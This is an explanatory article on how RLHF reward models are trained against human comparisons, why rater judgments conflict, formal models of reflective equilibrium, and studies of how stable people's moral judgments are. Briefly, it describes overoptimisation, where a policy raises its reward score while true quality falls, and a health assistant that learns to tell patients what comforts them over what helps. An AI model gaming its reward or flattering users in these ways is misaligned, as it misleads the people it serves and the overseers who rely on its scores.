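# Training value models against fixed human judgments: consistency, manipulability and stability of human feedback

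## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to hold human judgments fixed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments about its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the AI system then trains to score well with the reward model. Developers use RLHF when people can recognise a good output but can't specify in advance what makes it good. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human comparisons. OpenAI later applied the idea to language models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making the success of ChatGPT possible.

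RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI models do part of the judging. According to Lambert, academic studies find that preference data from AI models works about as well as human data, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Training corrects a reward model against human judgments, but people contradict themselves, change their minds and sometimes judge wrongly. Whether such judgments can still correct the model depends first on how the training procedure uses them.

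### The three steps

Suppose a user tells a medical assistant that a headache has lasted three days and asks whether to see a doctor. Answer A lists the warning signs that call for urgent care and recommends an appointment. Answer B is shorter and kinder. It says that most headaches pass and suggests drinking water, resting, and seeing someone if it gets worse. A rater, meaning a person whose judgments serve as training data, reads both and gives a verdict, "A is better than B".

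The first step of RLHF is to collect many such verdicts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But a verdict for A over B doesn't show whether A is good, since both answers may be wrong, as Lambert notes.

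In the second step, engineers train the reward model. They usually take a language model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the model until the answers raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.

The third step trains the policy, the AI system whose answers people will actually read. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues used the following reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

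$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which training started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term lowers the reward when the policy makes an answer much more probable than the starting model did. Without it, the policy can learn to produce kinds of answers that the reward model had little training data on, and that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Overoptimisation occurs when training goes so far that the score rises while true quality falls.

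Terminology varies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls the reward model a "preference model". In discussions of learning what people value, "value model" means the same thing. But in reinforcement learning, "value function" has long meant an estimate of the reward still to come from a given point. In one experiment, Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model to score finished summaries and a separate value function, which started as a copy of the reward model, to help the learning algorithm train the policy. The targets for a value function shift whenever the policy changes, whereas the targets for a reward model are the raters' verdicts.

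### From verdicts to numbers

Raters give choices, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 under which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is one half. If answer A scores 2.2 more than answer B, then $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.11, or about 0.9. Doubling the gap to 4.4 raises it to about 0.99. Adding a hundred points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the differences stay the same. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, so Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the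 human-written summaries.

A reward model outputs the probability that raters will prefer one answer to another, so researchers can check these probabilities against raters' actual choices. The model is well calibrated if the probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, when it gives answers a 0.9 probability of being preferred, raters should prefer them about 90% of the time. Calibration measures agreement with raters' judgments, so if those judgments are mistaken, even a perfectly calibrated model will reproduce the mistakes as often as raters make them.

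Fitting means choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to minimise the average, over the whole dataset, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the current gap is 2.2 in favour of A. A verdict for A then adds 0.1 to the loss, and a verdict for B adds 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters according to the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, which has a size of 0.1 for a verdict for A and 0.9 for a verdict for B. The two verdicts push the gap in opposite directions, so one verdict for B balances nine for A. If ten verdicts on this pair split nine to one in favour of A, and no other data interfere, the gap settles at the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2.

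The calculation does not test whether the tenth verdict was wrong, because the minimisation adjusts only $\theta$ and treats the verdicts as constants. The fitted gap is also the same whether ten people judged the pair and one disagreed, or a single rater judged it ten times and slipped once.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some mistakes even when one option is far better. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma + 0.05$, which cannot exceed 0.95. A judgment that contradicts the model's prediction then has less effect on the model, but it stays in the database exactly as the rater gave it.

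The training algorithm takes every label as given, but researchers do filter and change human judgments before it receives them. Raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and those pairs never entered the database. In an earlier project that Stiennon and colleagues describe, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a chat room and gave regular feedback. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, roughly as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The team had changed its raters' verdicts by changing the standard they applied, before passing the labels to the algorithm.

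### Three senses of "fixed"

To hold a judgment fixed can mean at least three things, and they come apart easily.

A verdict may be *frozen*, meaning that it sits in a dataset and does not change while the model trains. Every label in ordinary training is fixed in this sense, including careless ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and all three ratings are frozen.

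A verdict may instead be *firmly held*, which is a fact about the person. The rater would give the same verdict next month, and would still give it if the question were reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues add two signs from survey research, that the verdict predicts what the person actually chooses and that it fits with her related attitudes. A verdict can be firmly held without being right or appearing in any dataset.

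Finally, a verdict may be *protected*, meaning that somebody decides it will stand and that the reward model must change where it conflicts with the verdict. A protected verdict is called an anchor verdict. The protection need not be absolute, since whoever grants it can also state the grounds for reconsidering the verdict.

A verdict can be protected even if no rater firmly holds it. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user when it collected training data. For the final evaluation, it asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which it described as what it really cared about. A conscientious rater could prefer B under one instruction and A under the other without changing her own opinion of the two answers, because her employer's decision held her verdict in place.

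Much confusion comes from switching between these senses. Freezing a label is easy and automatic, but a frozen label is not evidence that the person would stand by it or that anyone has good reason to protect it.

### Why two verdicts conflict

Suppose the data contain both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for the headache question. These two judgments could have come about in several different ways.

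*Inconsistency* means that one person's verdicts conflict across repeated, equivalent or logically linked cases. For example, given a third answer, C, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. Fitted to those three verdicts alone, the Bradley-Terry model assigns all three answers the same reward. It then gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, as if the rater were indifferent.

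*Instability* is a change in one person's verdict on the same case over time, as when the rater chooses A in March and B in June. The two notions overlap when the same case comes back, but a change over time can be reasonable. She may have spent the spring reading about people who were needlessly frightened by medical checklists, and now stand by B. The difference between her verdicts isn't enough to show that either one was an error.

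*Manipulability* is how much verdicts shift under influences that give no good reason to change them. In the standard example from psychology, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate". Similarly, if the rater picks whichever headache answer appears on the left, the screen layout determines the verdict. The term also covers deliberate misreporting, such as when a rater chooses A against her own opinion to push the system towards caution.

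Raters can disagree honestly without any of these problems. For example, one rater thinks a medical assistant should never leave out a warning sign, while another thinks needless alarm does harm too. Each gives the same verdict every time, however the question is worded, and says what she thinks. Retraining either of them would remove information about what people value.

Agreement rates between raters don't show why raters disagree. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the disagreements in the other 27% may come from any mixture of slips, effects of how the responses were displayed, and settled differences of opinion. Researchers can detect inconsistency or instability only by asking the same person again, and the studies that have done so found a good deal of both.

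Even then, raters can conflict because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent while answering a different question from the others. A better instruction might resolve this kind of disagreement, but it would not resolve a real difference in values.

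### The assumption behind the standard method

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes the simple account of human verdicts used in ordinary RLHF. In this account, a human has desires consistent with some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$, and each piece of feedback depends on the example plus random noise. The paper also concedes that this account is wrong in several respects. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind it: each person already has a preference about the answers in front of her, the task captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal where people disagree. They object to the first two because RLHF treats each response as a report of an existing preference, when sometimes no such preference exists until the question creates it.

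The assumption is reasonable for part of the data. If one summary is accurate and the other is gibberish, raters understand the question, they have a stable view, and the interface hardly matters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks are like this. For less clear cases, they also accept the defence that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward gap of 1.1 expresses well. The defence fails when the rater has no view at all, as with the greeting, or when her choices follow the wording of the question, yet a reward model fits a number to those responses just as easily.

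Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so it is a mistake to treat preferences as static, complete and independent of context. If they are right, a rater who reverses her verdict because she has learned of a new reason is doing what a thoughtful judge should do, even though her reversal counts as noise under the standard assumption.

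### What has to give way

Human judgments can correct a reward model only if they stay fixed during training. If an engineer could change the labels along with the model to reduce the loss, they could push the loss towards zero for any ranking, even one that puts the worst answers first. They would only have to relabel each pair to match the model's scores and then widen the gaps between those scores. The labels would always agree with the model, so no one could use them to find its errors.

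Refusing all revision also fails, because it preserves raters' mistakes. Suppose the user in the headache case mentions, halfway through a long message, that the headache began after a fall. The rater skims past that line and prefers B for its tone. By her own standards, she would have chosen A if she had seen it. If her judgment stays fixed, the reward model is trained to score reassurance above a referral after a head injury, and the policy is then trained on those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Asking the same raters whether the finished system is good may not reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) says that such a test shows that the model fits the raters' evaluations, but leaves open whether those evaluations capture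 what matters.

So some verdicts must stand while the model changes, and others must themselves change. A conflict between model and verdict looks the same whether the model or the rater is at fault, so the conflict alone cannot show which to revise. The line about the fall can, because it is a reason that the rater would accept and that does not depend on the reward model's scores. Anyone who wants to revise verdicts as well as models needs reasons like that one. They also need some grounds for expecting the revisions to end in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgments and principles fit each other after each has been revised in light of the other.

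## Does mutual revision of judgments and principles settle, and on what?

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. They amend a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls applied the method to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

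Critics doubt that adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other leads different people to the same views, or makes their views more credible. For decades, critics and defenders argued from loose descriptions of the method. A formal model published in 2021 lets philosophers prove some of the disputed claims and test others by simulation.

### Considered judgments and provisional fixed points

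Rawls's method starts from *considered judgments*, which are moral judgments that a person makes when she knows the relevant facts, is calm, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also excludes judgments that people make hesitantly. Excluding these is controversial, because a person can be most confident where she is most wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. Rawls's filter would discard her best judgments before she could find principles that support them.

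The next step is to look for principles that fit the considered judgments, explain them and extend to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, either may change. Rawls nevertheless treated some convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination and religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points". A principle that permits religious persecution fails for that reason, and nobody has to defend the conviction again, though strong enough arguments could still overturn that conviction. Anchor verdicts have the same status in reward model training.

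Philosophers disagree about how much protection a judgment should get simply because a person started with it. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a presumption in their favour, so a person needs a reason to drop one. Michael DePaul gives them no priority and allows for something like a moral conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons most of what she believed. In the philosophy of logic, by contrast, Ben Martin holds that some judgments are not open to revision at all, such as the judgment that certain inferences in mathematical proofs are acceptable (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, *Reflective equilibrium*, 2025).

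How much can change also depends on what a person takes into account. In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she matches principles to her initial judgments and fixes a few inconsistencies. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields like psychology and economics. Any of her judgments may then change. Rawls endorsed the wide version, though he doubted that anyone could complete it.

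New facts can also force a revision. Brun and colleagues describe Manuel Cordes's example of the British rule against trying a person twice for the same crime. DNA testing made it possible to show that some acquitted people were guilty, and the rule then conflicted with people's judgments about those cases. According to Cordes, Britain gave up the rule because of this conflict.

Wide equilibrium can be circular. If a person believes a background theory only because it supports her favourite judgment, the theory adds nothing to the case for that judgment. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, therefore required background theories to have some independent support.

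### A formal model

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the narrow version into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a finite list of sentences about a topic, each paired with its negation, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's *commitments*, $C$, are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may still conflict through what they imply. Her *theory*, $T$, is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be fully consistent. The model keeps her *initial commitments*, $C_0$, to measure how far she has moved from them.

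A single number, the achievement function $Z$, scores each combination of commitments and theory:

$$Z(C,T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0)$$

The three weights are not negative and add up to one. *Account*, $A$, measures how well the theory fits the commitments. *Systematicity*, $S$, rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. *Faithfulness*, $F$, measures how much of $C_0$ the agent still accepts. Their formulas are

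$$A = 1-\left(\frac{d_A}{N}\right)^2, \qquad S = 1-\left(\frac{|T|-1}{|\overline{T}|}\right)^2, \qquad F = 1-\left(\frac{d_F}{N}\right)^2.$$

$N$ is the number of sentences, not counting their negations. The penalty $d_A$ grows by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the agent does not accept. The penalty $d_F$ grows by 1 for each initial commitment that the agent has dropped or now denies, while new commitments do not increase it. $|T|$ is the number of principles, and $|\overline{T}|$ is the number of sentences that the theory implies, including the principles themselves. Because the formulas square the penalties, a first misfit counts for little and each further one counts for more.

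The agent then alternates between two rules. She first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest $Z$. She then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest $Z$. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops at a fixed point, where neither rule changes anything.

### A judgment that gets reversed

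Andreas Freivogel, who has run many simulations of the model, illustrates it with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- *Judge*: a judge must not get an innocent woman convicted and executed, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.
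- *Let Die*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

The agent starts out committed to *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge*, with no view on *Let Die*. If *Let Die* is true, then *Judge* and *Bridge* are true and *Switch* is false. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table shows the two best options when the agent first chooses a theory, and the main alternatives when she then revises her commitments.

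| Step | Option | $A$ | $S$ | $F$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | *Let Die* alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Choose a theory | *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* as three principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Revise commitments | Reverse *Switch*, add *Let Die* | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Revise commitments | Keep *Switch*, add *Let Die* | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |

At the first step, a theory that lists the agent's three judgments fits them almost perfectly but explains nothing. *Let Die* contradicts one of her judgments but still scores higher, because it covers all the cases with a single principle. At the second step, she could keep *Switch* even though it contradicts her new theory, but reversing it raises $Z$ further. After that, neither rule changes anything. She now thinks that the bystander may not divert the trolley, and her theory implies exactly the commitments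 she holds.

She changed her mind about *Switch* without being given any new facts, because one principle explained her other two judgments and her judgment about *Switch* did not fit it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose article supplied the example, made the same reversal. She had long held that the bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008 she argued that he may not.

### Why the process ends, and where it can get stuck

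Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends. Under each rule, the agent picks an option with the highest available $Z$, and her current option is always available, so $Z$ never falls. Because she keeps what she has in a tie, any change she makes must raise $Z$. She can therefore never return to a combination she has left, since its $Z$ is lower than her current one. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations, so she must eventually stop making changes.

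The proof assumes that $Z$ stays the same, so the initial commitments, the weights, the sentences and the arguments between them must not change. If $C_0$ changed with the agent's latest opinions, a combination she had rejected could become attractive again, and the proof would no longer rule out an endless cycle of revisions.

Even when the process ends, it may not end at the *global optimum*, the combination with the highest $Z$. The agent changes her theory or her commitments, never both at once, so she can miss an improvement that requires changing them together. This happens in the trolley example if the weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness become 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. Simplicity now counts for less, so she adopts her three judgments as three separate principles, rejects *Let Die*, and stops with a score of 0.975. She would score 0.978 if she adopted *Let Die* and reversed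 *Switch*. But she can't get there, because changing only the theory would lower her score to 0.863 and changing only the commitments would lower it to 0.816.

In small examples, the process usually settles on a global optimum. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of initial commitments on one network of seven sentences, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. When they varied the weights instead, 88% were. They call a global optimum a *full equilibrium* only if its theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. Of the global optima that the process reached, 75% were full equilibria in the first test and 65% in the second.

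A larger test in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) was less encouraging. It compared the original model with three variants across 576,000 set-ups. Some variants replaced the squared penalties with linear ones, and some let the agent change only one sentence at a time. Full equilibria were rather rare overall, though more common at certain weights, and no variant was best on every measure. All four models usually removed contradictions and preserved existing consistency.

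The variants that change one sentence at a time matter because the original rules are unrealistic for people and impractical for computers. With 25 sentences, as in the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's article, an agent following the original rules would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every revision. Searching only nearby options is feasible, but Freivogel and Cacean found that it misses the global optimum more often as the number of sentences grows.

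### What it takes to keep a judgment

In the trolley example, once the agent has adopted *Let Die*, her choice about *Switch* depends on only two of the weights. Keeping *Switch* leaves one misfit between theory and commitments, which costs $\alpha_A (1/4)^2$. Reversing it leaves one departure from $C_0$, which costs $\alpha_F (1/4)^2$. So

$$Z_{\text{reverse}} - Z_{\text{keep}} = \frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_F}{16}.$$

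She reverses the judgment if account has more weight than faithfulness, and keeps it if faithfulness has more. Freivogel and Cacean prove that this threshold holds generally for the variants with linear penalties. The best combinations preserve every initial commitment if faithfulness outweighs account, and the theory fits the final commitments perfectly if account outweighs faithfulness.

A large weight on faithfulness is the model's closest counterpart to holding verdicts fixed, but it can preserve a judgment without correcting the theory. If account has a weight of 0.30 and the other two have 0.35 each, the agent still adopts *Let Die* because it remains the best theory. She then keeps *Switch* as well and stops there, with commitments that contradict each other.

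She could instead protect *Switch* directly by refusing to consider any theory that contradicts it. With Freivogel's original weights, this rules out *Let Die*, and her best remaining theory is the list of her three judgments. That list is not very systematic, so she soon shortens it. She drops either *Judge* or *Bridge*, first as a principle and then as a commitment, and later drops the other the same way. She ends up with *Switch* as her only principle and no opinion about the judge or the bridge.

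This result partly reflects a flaw in the measure of systematicity. A theory with a single principle gets the maximum score however little it implies, which Freivogel and Cacean list as a shortcoming. But the example also shows that protecting one judgment can shift the revisions needed for agreement onto unprotected judgments. Beisbart and colleagues note that a more realistic model would give each commitment its own weight, since people hold some views more firmly than others.

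### Do people with different starting points end up agreeing?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that two people can follow the method perfectly and reach different equilibria because they started with different judgments. They suggest this is a defect, since a good method of inquiry should bring careful people's views together over time. Rawls had left open whether even one person has a unique equilibrium.

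Freivogel tested the worry with 26,000 simulations, in a study that Brun and colleagues summarise. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments over seven sentences and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments. In 13,621 of the simulations (52%), the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of these, it could reach only one, however it resolved ties. On 2,444 networks, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and on 648 of those networks (27%) both led to the same one.

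So the starting point often determines the outcome, and different starting points usually lead to different outcomes. Freivogel also chose weights that make full equilibria common, so the first figure is weak evidence of how often other weights would produce them.

Two agents' commitments can become more alike without becoming identical. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, and the pairs also came to agree on slightly more individual sentences. Part of the rise in compatibility has little to do with the agents converging. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other set, so an agent who only removed her own contradictions would raise the figure. Also, 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended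 incompatible.

A harsher version of the objection is that the method can justify anything. Freivogel tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments on each of 30 networks. In a typical network, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of judgments. However, in all 30 networks, every sentence and its negation each belonged to at least one full equilibrium, so in these simulations the method never ruled out any individual judgment for everyone.

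T. M. Scanlon replies, without relying on agreement, that reaching an equilibrium carefully does not show that a person is justified in accepting it. When two people's equilibria differ, they should trace where they diverged and ask at each point whether one of them made the worse decision. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, which Scanlon regards as pluralism, not relativism. His reply is reasonable, but if it is right, equilibrium alone cannot settle a dispute.

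Folke Tersman proposes to reduce the disagreement by limiting which judgments people start from. As Brun and colleagues explain, he argues that a judgment does not count as considered if equally competent people reject it, so nobody should use it as a starting point. This removes many of the differences between people's starting points. It also leaves each person with fewer judgments to use in choosing between theories, as Tersman admits, so more than one theory is likely to fit the remaining judgments.

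### Does the order of revision matter?

Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson object that the result can depend on how a person resolves conflicts along the way. There are often several reasonable ways to resolve a conflict, and the one she chooses may determine which conflicts she meets next. Two people could then start with identical judgments and finish with different ones.

Freivogel's simulations probably understate this problem. In the original model, the agent reviews every possible theory at once and then every possible set of commitments, so she never considers individual judgments one after another. Her path can vary only when she breaks ties at random.

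*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models agents who consider one case at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which sets how similar another case must be for the principle to cover it. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with her principle, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case.

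Groups of ten agents who had little in common reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting everyone from the same principle helped, but agents still diverged. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle forced another choice, and the choices accumulated. Even agents with the same starting principle, intuitions and order of cases did not always agree. Agents converged well when they shared a starting principle, an order of cases, a way of resolving conflicts and a ranking of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it unlikely that real people would ever share that much.

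The agents probably diverge partly because an agent never reconsiders a case once she has accepted or rejected it, and every later principle must respect her decision. This design guarantees that each agent finishes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that agents might agree more often if they could keep setting conflicts aside or reopening cases, but some might then never finish.

Courts handle a similar problem with precedent, since judges must try to rule consistently with earlier decisions. Brun and colleagues describe a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which agents could take into account how others had classified a case. The more the agents communicated, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. But a group that follows its own precedents may agree because of which case it happened to decide first, so its agreement is weak evidence that the principle is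 right.

The order of cases can also change the judgments themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of moral scenarios influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Someone who knows this can try to compensate, for example by reconsidering the cases in a different order, but only if she is willing to reopen judgments she has already made.

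### Does the method only tidy up prejudices?

Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This complaint contains two objections that need different answers. The first is that the method is too conservative and leaves people roughly where they began. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. The trolley example supports them, since the agent gives up *Switch* under Freivogel's weights but keeps it when faithfulness outweighs account.

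The reply raises the question of who chooses the weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method prescribes them, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. In that last case, a dogmatist can put nearly all the weight on faithfulness and still claim to follow the method.

Brandt's second objection is about credibility, and changing the weights does not answer it. He saw no reason to think a person's initial confidence in a moral judgment indicates that the judgment is correct. The agent in the trolley example changes her mind about *Switch* only because it conflicts with a principle she adopted to explain *Judge* and *Bridge*, which were also initial judgments. If all three were prejudices, she has used two of them to reject the third.

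Kelly and McGrath give the extreme example of someone who calmly and confidently judges that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions would not exclude that judgment. They propose that people start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. Defenders of the method answer that nobody can apply this filter without first deciding which moral judgments are justified, which the method is supposed to help with. The encyclopedia compares the person in this example to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. The scientist's conclusions may be unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure, and few people would blame the procedure. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because other scientists can test the creationist's claims against observations that don't depend on his convictions, and it is less clear what would play that role in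 ethics.

Wide equilibrium is the best candidate because it takes into account evidence about where judgments come from. Peter Singer, who had criticised Rawls's method in 1974 as too subjective, offered such evidence in 2005. He argued that people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge but accept diverting a trolley because humans evolved among threats of close physical violence, whereas switches are a recent invention. He thought it morally irrelevant how long a method of killing has existed, and concluded that philosophers should stop giving such judgments a central role.

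Singer's argument gives the agent in the trolley example a reason to distrust *Bridge*, one of the two judgments that led her to give up *Switch*. Defenders of wide equilibrium can accept this, and revise or exclude *Bridge* if they find his explanation convincing. Singer anticipated this response and objected that a method able to absorb every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. Scanlon concedes most of the charge, but answers that the method still forbids declaring any class of judgments justified before the process begins or shutting any class of considered judgments out of it. Those prohibitions have real content, but the agent must still decide for herself whether Singer's explanation is a good enough reason to give up *Bridge*.

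## How often do people give the same judgment twice?

The agent in the trolley example starts from a fixed set of judgments, but a real person might give a different set next week and then reach a different equilibrium without having learned anything in between. Researchers have tested how likely this is by asking the same people the same questions again.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas, including the footbridge dilemma. In each one, someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", then again about a week later. The researchers changed the characters' names so that fewer people would notice the repetition.

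On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share who crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas and was 10% for the footbridge dilemma. Over the whole set, 54% of participants crossed the midpoint at least once, so a few erratic people do not explain these figures.

Most of these changes look like instability without a reason behind it. Participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 19% of the changes that crossed the midpoint. Changes made for good reasons should also mostly have lasted, but when 241 participants answered a third time, those who had crossed the midpoint before had nearly five times the odds of crossing it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede, however, that people may answer survey questions less carefully than they would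 judge real events.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Asking someone a question twice can show that she changed her mind, but not how often she would choose each option if asked many times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions up to 20 times. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, and participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second, with the patients and their details rearranged on the screen.

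The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the repeated choices and the other three to divide people. One of the divisive choices was which of two patients should get a kidney. The first would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. People chose the first patient in 53% of all answers.

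The two studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but many dropped out. The results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, and these people may be more conscientious than most raters. Boerstler and colleagues measured a person's *stability* on a choice as the share of her answers in which she chose the patient she picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable.

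In the study of 52 people, average stability was about 99% on the uncontroversial choices and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six choices. In the study of 19 people, stability was again about 99% on the uncontroversial choices, and it was 95%, 94% and 90% on the other three. Only the choice with 90% stability divided people as much as the researchers had intended.

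Stability is higher than the chance that a person gives the same answer twice. It can't fall below 50%, because one of the patients must get at least half of her choices. Even someone who tossed a coin 20 times would be about 59% stable on average, because the tosses would rarely split evenly. Suppose a person gives her usual answer with probability $q$ each time, and her answers don't influence one another. Two answers then match if both are her usual one or neither is:

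$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 1 - 2q + 2q^2$$

At $q = 0.86$ this is about 0.76, so a person who is 86% stable would contradict herself about a quarter of the time when asked twice. The average chance of a match across the whole group is higher, about 80%, because stability on the controversial choices varied, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points and some people near 50% and others at 100%. Averaging the formula over this spread adds twice the variance, or about 0.04.

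### Why the answers changed

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. For the two patients described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. Excluding quick responses did not raise stability. Participants also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change a repeated choice less than 2% of the time.

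The amount of information wasn't the main cause either. In one of the uncontroversial choices, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial choices, and stability was still 99%.

A better explanation is that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then summed the weights into a priority score for each patient. On the controversial choices, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The method may produce part of that correlation, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the model estimates closer scores for them.

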